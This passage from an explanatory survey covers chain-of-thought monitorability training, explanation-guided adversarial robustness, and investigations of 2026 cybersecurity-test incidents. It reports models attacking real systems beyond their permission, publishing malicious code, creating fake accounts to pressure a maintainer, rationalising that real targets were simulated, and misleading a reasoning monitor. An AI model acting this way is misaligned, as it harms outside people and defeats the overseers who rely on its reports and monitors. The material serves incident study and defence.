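If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the only alternative, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If the reasoning makes no difference, the reward is zero. A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code, so a second term penalises changes in which outputs follow a given text.

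For the brief reasoner, this training recovered 56% of the lost score while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. For the cheating model, it raised the monitor's detection rate to 37%, so almost two thirds of the cheats still went undetected, and the monitor falsely flagged 3.9% of honest solutions. Without the second term, detection rose to 55%, but false alarms rose to 20%. Rewarding longer reasoning instead raised detection to only 3.9%.

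This method trains the chain of thought directly, which developers have been trying to avoid. But no monitor takes part in the training, so the model gets no feedback about what a monitor would flag. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that a training objective can't guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think a developer might reasonably train on the reasoning if doing so greatly improved the model's behaviour and reduced monitorability only slightly.

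It isn't clear how much pressure is too much. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research judged in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised.

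## Training models on their explanations to make them robust

Penalising a language model for incriminating reasoning can teach it to leave that reasoning out. Methods such as SmoothGrad instead explain an image classifier with heatmaps built from its gradients. These gradients follow mathematically from the classifier's parameters, so training can change them only by changing the classifier. Researchers have therefore tried to make classifiers more robust by training them to have better gradients.

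### A penalty for the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let a person mark features that a model should ignore, and penalised the model in training if its gradients were large on those features. Their loss has three parts:

loss = right answers + right reasons + small parameters

right answers = −Σₙ Σₖ y(n,k) log p(n,k)

right reasons = λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ [A(n,j) × ∂/∂x(n,j) Σₖ log p(n,k)]²

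small parameters = λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here n indexes the training examples, k the classes and j the input features. The model gives class k a probability p(n,k) for example n. The label y(n,k) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the first part is the usual penalty for wrong answers. A(n,j) is 1 if someone has marked feature j of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative beside it measures how much the log probabilities change when that feature, x(n,j), changes slightly. The last part keeps the model's parameters θ small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

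In the lesion classifier, the gradient of the score with respect to each feature is that feature's weight. If someone marked the ruler and the penalty applied directly to the score, each photograph would add λ₁ × 2.0² = 4λ₁ to the loss. Halving the ruler's weight would cut this to λ₁.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the network reached on digits without squares. In a simpler task, marking 50 examples (0.2% of the data) was enough to switch the network from one rule to another, as long as every training batch included some of them.

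Engineers normally choose settings like λ₁ by checking accuracy on held-out data, but those data usually contain the same shortcut, so a model that uses it would score better. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two parts of the loss are about equal.

The method assumes that the explanation is faithful. A gradient describes the model exactly, but only for tiny changes around one input. A deep network could score photographs with a ruler differently from photographs without one, even if small changes to either kind barely affect its scores. It would then avoid the penalty while still using the ruler.

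It also assumes that somebody knows which feature is irrelevant, perhaps from one of the methods for finding shortcuts, and that person can often just paint over the rulers. Ross and colleagues argue that a soft penalty is safer than deleting whatever people mark, because the marks are imprecise, but they didn't measure the difference. When nobody knows the shortcut, they train a series of models, penalising each one for relying on the features that mattered most to its predecessors, and an expert chooses among them. On the digits, the second model already ignored the squares, although some later ones used them again.

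### From irrelevant features to adversarial examples

A model that ignores irrelevant features can also be harder to attack. Suppose an attacker may change every feature of a lesion photograph by the same amount, in whichever direction helps. For a linear classifier, the smallest change that brings the score to zero is

smallest change = |score| / sum of the absolute weights

A large, irregular lesion without a ruler has the input (1, 1, 0) and a score of 0.7. The weights add up to 0.4 + 0.3 + 2.0 = 2.7, so a change of 0.7/2.7, or about 0.26, is enough. With the ruler's weight removed, the attacker needs 0.7/0.7 = 1, almost four times as much. (The calculation treats the ruler as a reading that can shift slightly in either direction.)

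Removing the weight makes labels harder to change, whether or not they are correct. The classifier still labels the small melanoma harmless, and that wrong label is now harder to change too.

Later in 2017, Ross and Doshi-Velez tested gradient penalties against adversarial examples in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They penalised the gradient of the classification loss with respect to every feature, which amounts to marking every feature as irrelevant to some degree. Because nobody has to specify which features the model should use, this penalty treats the gradient only as a measure of sensitivity and ignores what it reveals about the model's reasons.

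The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images with their correct labels. In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

average over examples of: max over |δⱼ| ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y)

where δ is the attacker's change to the input x, y is the correct label and ε is the largest change allowed to any feature. Programs approximate the maximum with an attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

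attacked image = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns to the allowed range whenever it leaves it.

On three sets of digit and letter images, Ross and Doshi-Velez found that networks with the gradient penalty were the most resistant to large changes designed to fool other networks. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better for changes up to the size used in training. The penalised networks still seemed vulnerable to attackers with access to those networks' gradients. Combining both defences worked best on photographs of house numbers.

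The attacks on penalised networks also looked more sensible to people, and often had to redraw the handwritten digit to succeed. In a pilot study, 11 participants agreed with the attacker's chosen digit for 16.4% of the altered digits aimed at a penalised network, compared with 2.0% of those aimed at an ordinary one.

### Explanation-guided adversarial training

Two methods from 2026 combine explanations with adversarial training. In March, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, described a method called EGAT. For every training image, it does the following:

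1. Attack the image with PGD.
2. Compute heatmaps for the original and attacked images with Grad-CAM, an attribution method that weights the activations of a late layer by their effect on the class score.
3. Compare the original's heatmap with a guide map of where the evidence should be. To avoid the cost of human annotation, the guide is a greyscale copy of the image.
4. Blend the image with another of the same class, and check both the label and the heatmap of the blend.
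5. Adjust the network to reduce the total loss:

loss = classification + 0.5 × attack + guide + blend

The attack term measures how far the predicted probabilities move under attack, plus 0.2 times the change in the heatmap.

The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on eight datasets, four of photographs of five kinds of object and four of wildlife pictures from camera traps in different places. They compared EGAT with ordinary training and six other methods, including a gradient penalty like that of Ross and Doshi-Velez. Under a ten-step PGD attack with ε = 0.02 (about 5 of the 255 brightness levels), EGAT was the most accurate on every dataset. On the LabelMe dataset, it classified 55.7% of attacked images correctly, compared with 7.3% for the next best method.

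The paper's ablations, which remove one component at a time, suggest where this gain came from. The table shows accuracy under attack at the four camera-trap locations.

| Training | Location 38 | Location 43 | Location 46 | Location 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.8% | 16.4% | 3.6% | 12.1% |
| EGAT without the attack term | 36.2% | 18.9% | 4.4% | 26.6% |
| EGAT without the guide | 54.3% | 49.6% | 42.8% | 62.4% |
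| Full EGAT | 54.5% | 48.3% | 42.4% | 55.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from training on attacked images, and the guide adds nothing. Across all eight datasets, accuracy under attack averaged 58.1% without the guide and 56.5% with it. Chen and colleagues accept that developers who don't need explanations could leave the guide out, but they recommend it where people have to check the model's reasons. Their measures of explanation quality give limited support to this recommendation. With the guide, removing the highlighted region reduced the model's confidence more, as it should, on only four of the eight datasets. On six of the eight, the highlighted region alone became less sufficient for the prediction.

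The ablations don't show whether explanations contributed in other ways. The version without the guide still penalises changes in the heatmap, and the version without the attack term removes both this penalty and the attacked images. The comparisons also leave out plain PGD training, which would show what attacked images achieve alone.

A greyscale copy of an image is also a poor measure of which pixels are relevant, because it gives high values to bright pixels. In a photograph of a skin lesion, the white ruler and healthy skin would get higher values than the dark melanoma.

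Chen and colleagues showed that better guidance helps when the type of photograph changes. For networks tested on three unfamiliar datasets, replacing the greyscale guides with human annotations raised accuracy on unattacked images from 38.2% to 40.2%, from 39.0% to 45.4% and from 46.6% to 56.8%. EGAT did better than the simple gradient penalty on all three datasets with human guides, but worse on two of them with greyscale guides. This agrees with the digit experiment, where the benefit also came from a person's knowledge of which features mattered.

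### Refinement with LIME

The other method, from January, replaces the person with a second network. Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, start with an ordinary classifier and use LIME to score the parts of its input. They flag a feature as spurious in any of three situations:

- It has a high LIME score, but a separate ResNet-50 that serves as a reference doesn't rely on it.
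- The classifier is very sensitive to it, but the reference gives it little importance.
- Its LIME score varies widely when the image changes slightly.

The program then blanks out the flagged features and retrains the classifier with the loss

classification + α × loss on FGSM-attacked images + λ × average squared gradient on flagged features

where α and λ set the weight of the last two terms. It then computes new LIME scores and repeats the process until the robustness or the explanations settle.

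The experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. With ε = 0.01, the refined model correctly classified 71.4% of PGD-attacked CIFAR-10 images, compared with 44.1% for the original. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 42.0% and 23.1%. The refined model had trained on attacked images and the original hadn't, so some improvement was almost certain even if the LIME scores were useless. The paper mentions ablation studies in its conclusion but reports no results from them, and it doesn't compare the method with adversarial training alone, so the gain from LIME is unknown.

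Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. Under the same kind of attack, the refined model averaged 84.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur or fog. This is higher than its accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images without these corruptions, which should be easier to classify. The original model also scored higher on the corrupted images, so the two tests probably differed in some way that the paper doesn't describe.

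The paper's mathematical argument has a gap too. It derives a minimum size for a successful attack by leaving the flagged features out of the gradient, on the grounds that training has made their gradients small. But an attacker can still use small gradients. Suppose retraining reduced the ruler's weight to 0.1 instead of zero. The formula would give a minimum change of 0.7/0.7 = 1 for the large lesion, but a change of 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88, would succeed.

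The reference network is a further weakness, because it may share the classifier's shortcuts, and the program would then treat them as legitimate evidence.

### Do clear gradients cause robustness?

Both methods assume that a model with sensible explanations is harder to fool. The idea has some basis, because the gradients of adversarially trained networks often trace the outline of the object, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same clarity with randomized smoothing, a defence that averages a classifier's answers over noisy copies of the image, so the clarity seems to come from robustness itself and not from one training procedure. But according to *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019), the relationship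 between robustness and clear gradients holds only on average for networks more complicated than a linear model.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, provide a mathematical reason for part of this pattern. They studied networks with one hidden layer and a training objective closely related to adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and the allowed attack shrinks, they proved, training selects a classifier that is as accurate as possible while balancing low complexity against a small value of

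average over inputs of (|gradient for feature 1| + |gradient for feature 2| + …)

Minimising a sum of absolute values tends to push many of its terms to zero, so only a few pixels stand out in the heatmap. For a linear classifier, the sum is the total of the absolute weights, which is 2.7 in the lesion example.

This also shows why adversarial training might not stop a classifier from relying on the ruler. A limit on total weight favours the most predictive features, and the ruler was one of them in the training photographs. An attacker who can change each feature by only 0.26 can't make a whole ruler appear or disappear. The classifier could therefore be robust and have a clean heatmap, but one centred on the ruler. Adversarial training protects against small changes to any feature. Removing a ruler is a large change, which the penalty of Ross and colleagues protects against once a person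 has identified the ruler as a problem.

To find out whether clear gradients can produce robustness, researchers have to create them without using attacked images. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, did this by giving the network a target gradient for every class. If a picture of a cat should look more like a dog, for example, the gradient for "dog" should point from the cat picture toward dogs. Their loss is

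classification + λ × sum over classes of (1 − cosine of the angle between the gradient and its target)

The cosine depends only on direction, so this training doesn't directly reward small gradients. One version took its targets from the average image of each class, and another took them from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

The tests ran AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, on a ResNet-18 classifying CIFAR-10 images. In the table, the per-pixel limit allows each pixel to change by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, and the overall limit caps the total size of the change across the image.

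| Training | No attack | Per-pixel limit | Overall limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients toward class averages | 81.4% | 11.2% | 47.3% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 24.0% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial training, per-pixel limit | 82.5% | 37.6% | 56.6% |
| Adversarial training, overall limit | 86.8% | 19.6% | 60.8% |

Training for clear gradients therefore made the network much more robust, though usually not as robust as adversarial training against the same kind of attack did. But it worked better than adversarial training in two cases, with a smaller dataset and with a vision transformer trained from scratch.

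Ganz and colleagues also measured what the gradient targets add to adversarial training, a comparison missing from the evaluations of the two 2026 methods. Adding the targets to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised accuracy under the per-pixel attack from 43.5% to 45.8% and accuracy on clean images from 83.0% to 84.6%. The improvement is small, but it was measured with a strong test against a strong baseline.

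In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) ran similar tests on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. They penalised only the size of the gradients on unattacked images, much as Ross and Doshi-Velez had done. Against AutoAttack changes of up to 4 brightness levels, their transformer classified 51.6% of images correctly, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training. Each training step took about 63% as much computing time as adversarial training. Earlier penalties had probably done worse partly because of ReLU, a common component whose output has a sharp corner. With the penalty, a ResNet-50 reached only 6.8% using ReLU, but 30.0% using a smooth replacement.

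In a separate experiment, they rewarded the model when its gradients matched the edges in the picture, without penalising large gradients. That alone raised accuracy under attack from zero to 35.0%. They take this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness.

The same experiment also shows the limits of this claim. The edge-trained network's heatmaps matched the edges better than those of the adversarially trained network (a correlation of 0.61 against 0.56), but the edge-trained network was far less robust. Clearer or steadier explanations don't always make a network more robust. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) added a smoothing step to adversarially trained networks to stop their heatmaps from shifting when the output barely changed. On pictures of clothing, the heatmaps became steadier, but accuracy under attack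 fell from 67.7% to 66.8%.

Training for clear gradients probably makes a network more robust because it restricts what the network can respond to, not because people find the result readable. If the score for "dog" rises only when a picture becomes more dog-like, a faint pattern of noise has less effect on it. In a related account, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) attributes clear gradients to robustness to changes that lead away from realistic images. The link between robustness and human perception may be specific to pictures. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that in other kinds of data, robust features often don't match patterns that people recognise, and adversarial training can make a model harder to explain.

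### When weak tests make a defence look strong

Any defence that works on gradients is easy to overestimate, because most attacks use gradients too. Suppose an engineer multiplies all three weights of the lesion classifier by 100. The classifier assigns the same labels as before, and a change of 0.26 still flips the large lesion's label, because 70/270 equals 0.7/2.7. But the lesion's score is now 70, and the corresponding probability is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The loss and its gradient are then zero, so FGSM has no direction to follow. It leaves the photograph unchanged, and the classifier wrongly appears perfectly robust in the test.

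Ross and Doshi-Velez saw this effect, called gradient masking, in networks trained with defensive distillation, in which a network learns from the softened probabilities of an earlier one. On two of their three datasets, FGSM attacks on these networks often didn't alter the images at all. When the researchers instead used images altered to fool another network, the apparent robustness vanished. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts that many other defences relied on masked gradients and failed against stronger attacks. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay, 2019) noted that these failures had made researchers sceptical of defences based on small gradients.

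*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports that experts recommend using several different attacks, checking that each has run long enough to stop improving, and including adaptive attacks designed for the defence being tested. AutoAttack covers the first two recommendations. It combines four attacks: two improved forms of PGD, one attack that searches for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, which tries random changes to square patches and doesn't need gradients. However, it runs the same attacks on every model, so it doesn't replace an adaptive attack.

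Ganz et al. and Rodríguez-Muñoz et al. both used AutoAttack. Rodríguez-Muñoz et al. also went through a published checklist of common mistakes and confirmed that accuracy fell toward zero as they allowed larger changes to the input. If it hadn't, the attack would have been failing for some reason other than real robustness.

The tests of the two 2026 methods were weaker. Wang and colleagues used only FGSM and PGD, and didn't report how many steps PGD took. Chen and colleagues added a stronger variant of FGSM and an attack based on a diffusion model. Neither study used AutoAttack or reported an attack adapted to its defence. In both studies, PGD did more damage than single-step FGSM, so there is no sign of the crudest kind of gradient masking.

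The undefended networks give more reason for doubt, because a strong attack should defeat them almost completely. On ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that ten-step PGD reduced an ordinary ResNet-50 to 0.25% accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' tests, an ordinary ResNet-50 still got 38.5% of images right on one dataset, although the attack had as many steps and a slightly higher limit. Part of the difference may be because that dataset has five classes, while ImageNet has 1,000. The original CIFAR-10 model in Wang and colleagues' study kept 44.1% accuracy. If the attacks in these last two studies were too weak to defeat an undefended model, the defended models may also be less robust than reported.

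## Explaining the 2026 cybersecurity test incidents

No training method makes a model withstand everything, so developers also need to recover from failures, and preventing a repeat usually requires knowing what went wrong. In the summer of 2026, investigators had several serious failures to explain. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during security tests, and the company later found a fourth incident. In each test, the model had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security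 companies that scan new packages for threats.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in July, during tests in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm. In both sets of tests, the models ran without their usual safeguards against cyber misuse.

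Anthropic and AISI both read the models' written reasoning, questioned the models separately and replayed the scenarios with changes. Anthropic also examined the models' activations.

### The models' own accounts

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic accepted such statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

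Investigators showed each piece of evidence that Mythos 5 had received during the incident separately to fresh copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces likely to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly described only about 1% of the evidence as real. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the rest was real.

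Some gap between the model and the fresh copies is reasonable, because the original prompt had ruled out internet access and the copies saw only isolated evidence. But the model also treated signs of a real network as proof of an elaborate simulation, and never systematically tested whether the network was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had discounted the evidence in a way that favoured continuing the task, and called this biased reasoning.

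Asking the model directly gave inconsistent results. Investigators stopped the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might, but this share later fell to almost zero. The rate also depended on wording, rising from 13% to 27% when investigators described the question as a private note. When the model admitted some chance of harm and investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. At least some of these answers can't have been honest reports of what it believed.

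### Replaying an incident with one fact changed

A replay can test a proposed cause without relying on the model's account. Investigators cut the transcript just before a harmful action, change one fact and let the model continue many times. They then compare how often it takes the action with and without the change:

effect of the fact = share of edited replays with the action − share of unedited replays with the action

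The method extends prompt editing to a whole incident. When a replay lasts several steps, a second model simulates the outside world's responses, so no action reaches a real system.

Anthropic's replays of Claude Opus 4.7 show how this can separate two explanations. Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's. Its reasoning acknowledged that the company was real, so either it didn't care about permission or it thought it had permission. Its answers didn't settle the matter. Asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when investigators then asked who had granted it, it always conceded that it had none. The replays gave a clearer result:

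| Change to the transcript | Replays in which the model accessed the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access wasn't permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The notice about permission lowered the rate from 69% to 23%. This drop of 46 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance, and nearly all the remaining cases involved only reading pages or data. The business record, which was evidence that the company was real, made almost no difference. Judging by the percentages, each row had about 48 replays, so the test could have missed a modest effect of the record.

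Mythos 5, by contrast, did not change its behavior when investigators added signs that the network was real just before it committed to its plan. With these signs, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays either way. Someone who read only its reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the signs made it less likely to take those actions.

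In every replay, a direct statement that Mythos 5 had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. So the model could respond to the fact that a target was real, but strong hints that it was real weren't enough.

Replays can also show whether an outcome was typical. An internal research model at Anthropic had stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. When investigators replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome had been lucky, even though it looked like good judgement. The real name did matter, because the model never stopped when the company name was fictitious. If the chance of stopping were an independent 5.5% in every ten actions, the model would still have had a 57%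 chance of continuing through 100 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they aren't, the model might have continued much longer.

Another experiment measured how quickly an instruction lost its effect. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came after it. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. Anthropic suspects the model continued partly because it had already started.

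The replays may also exaggerate how often a model would misbehave from a fresh start, because they begin partway through a transcript that already contains misconduct. The invented responses may not be realistic either. Investigators also have to decide which fact to change, and the written reasoning was most useful for this. It showed that one model kept referring to a simulation and another kept assuming it had permission. Investigators then used replays to test whether those ideas affected the models' behavior.

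### The replays of the UK test

In August, AISI's researchers didn't yet know when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). They investigated this in October by replaying the attack on the software project from just before the model submitted its code (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

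Long tasks exceed what a model can read at once, so software periodically replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues edited this summary. They first removed misleading words such as "persona", which the model had used for real people when writing the summary. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of editing and counted an attack as continuing if the model carried out, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.

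The clarifications changed what Mythos 5 said when asked, but not what it did. After about four clarifications, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 replays, but it stopped in the other 22, so it was following the summary to some extent. An explicit prohibition influenced the model far more than facts from which it should have inferred one.

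This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a direct statement about the real internet stopped Mythos 5. The position of the information may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the last result before the model's next step, while AISI put its clarifications in a summary followed by up to 50 turns. AISI also started from a later point, when the model had already prepared its code. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits how the reminder's effect faded.

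Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

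To find out how the models reached the wrong conclusion, Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Another, circular argument was that the exercise must have a solution, so the people the model needed to attack must be part of the exercise.

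Järviniemi and colleagues regard this as evidence of motivated reasoning, partly because every invalid argument supported continuing. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and so most arguments that the maintainer wasn't real were bound to be bad. Better evidence is that Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, which makes it unlikely that the model couldn't reason well enough.

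Anthropic's independent assessment of the same test, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), found unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. Anthropic judged the behaviour severe, and Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) summarised it as overreach and dishonesty. The fake accounts are an important difference from the four earlier incidents, in which Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence.

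Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behave better. Anthropic suggested in September that better training was responsible, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models recognise the test. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But in only 2% of runs did Mythos 5 write that it might be in an alignment test, and the newer Claude models wrote this much more often. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to remove the signs of a test and leave everything else the same.

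### What the activations added

Anthropic also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 hadn't written down. It used natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) and a tool called the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word.

The NLA descriptions suggested that the environment was real at 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model had explicitly called it simulated. In the template lens, words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" were active slightly more often when the model called its environment simulated (11.6% of positions) than in comparable text (8.2%). In 4% of the model's answers to follow-up questions, the NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing".

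The NLA findings agree with the replays but add little to them. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that would let it continue, so the NLA may only have described that text. NLAs also invent details, and Anthropic considers the results weak and inconclusive on their own. The strongest findings came from replays, which require editing a transcript and rerunning the model but no access to its activations.

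### Repairs with and without an explanation

The most urgent fixes didn't depend on knowing why the models had acted as they did. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet, as intended. When Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on 31 August, the detailed analysis was still under way, but the company had already introduced monitors that halt a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, and stricter requirements for the partners who run tests. UK AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves.

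Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, saw a simpler fault behind these incidents and similar ones at other companies. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told Scientific American for its article *AI agents went rogue again*.

The investigation did reveal a fault in an existing Anthropic monitor that reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions. When Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through it, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. It flagged about 50% with the reasoning removed, so the explanation had a large negative uplift. But hiding the reasoning from every monitor would be a mistake, because the same monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if that model hadn't written about the harm. Anthropic plans to make the monitor harder to mislead.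 Its classifiers for cyber misuse flagged more than 40% of turns in each of the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth, but it doesn't use them in security tests because they also flag legitimate exercises.

New tests also followed. Before each release, Anthropic now runs a security exercise that mixes signs of simulation and reality and has no permitted solution, a combination it had never tested before. UK AISI built its own simulated version and used it to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026) reported that the model attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A good description of the incidents would have been enough to build a rough copy, but the causal analysis helped identify which features to include.

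Changes to training depend most on the explanation, which is still incomplete. Anthropic found no single root cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in about 2% to 4% of the training episodes it checked, but didn't become more common as training went on. One likely contributor is that Mythos 5's final training lacked some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic had left them out partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. When it trained an earlier version of Mythos 5 further with more exercises of this kind, the average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake and is adding more such exercises.

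The investigation also supports an easier fix, which is to give models a working way to quit. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its impossible task, but the command for doing so was broken. It tried to give up seven more times. In replays, Anthropic gave the internal research model a way to end its task without penalty. When this option was available from the moment the original target disappeared, the model always used it within four turns.

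## Helping people notice an AI system's errors

The investigators of the 2026 incidents could study a few failures for weeks, but a person who supervises an AI system in daily use has to notice an error among many correct outputs before it does harm. The EU's AI Act will require such supervision for high-risk systems, and will also require that people can interpret the systems' outputs.

### Three duties in the AI Act

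*Article 13* of the EU AI Act requires that organisations using a high-risk AI system be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must state how accurate, robust and secure it proved in testing, and what could make it less so.

*Article 14* requires effective human oversight. Overseers must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly with the tools available, override it and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

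*Article 15* requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and resilient to outsiders who exploit its weaknesses. The article mentions backups and fail-safe plans but not explanation. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also read these duties as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance.

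The Act therefore treats explanation and resilience as separate duties, linked only through the human overseer. Under Article 14, oversight is meant to protect particularly against risks that persist despite the other requirements. An explanation improves resilience if it helps the overseer catch an error that the other safeguards missed. But none of the three articles requires a provider to measure whether overseers catch more errors with an explanation than without one.

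The Act is also vague about what counts as a sufficient explanation, as Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* They examined company law, data protection, product safety and liability, and concluded that current methods don't fully meet the needs of any of these fields, especially the need for explanations that describe the model correctly.

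None of the three duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

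### The flat with three bathrooms

The law assumes that people who can interpret a system will supervise it better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this assumption with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple linear model. They all saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula. The shorter of the formula's two versions added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

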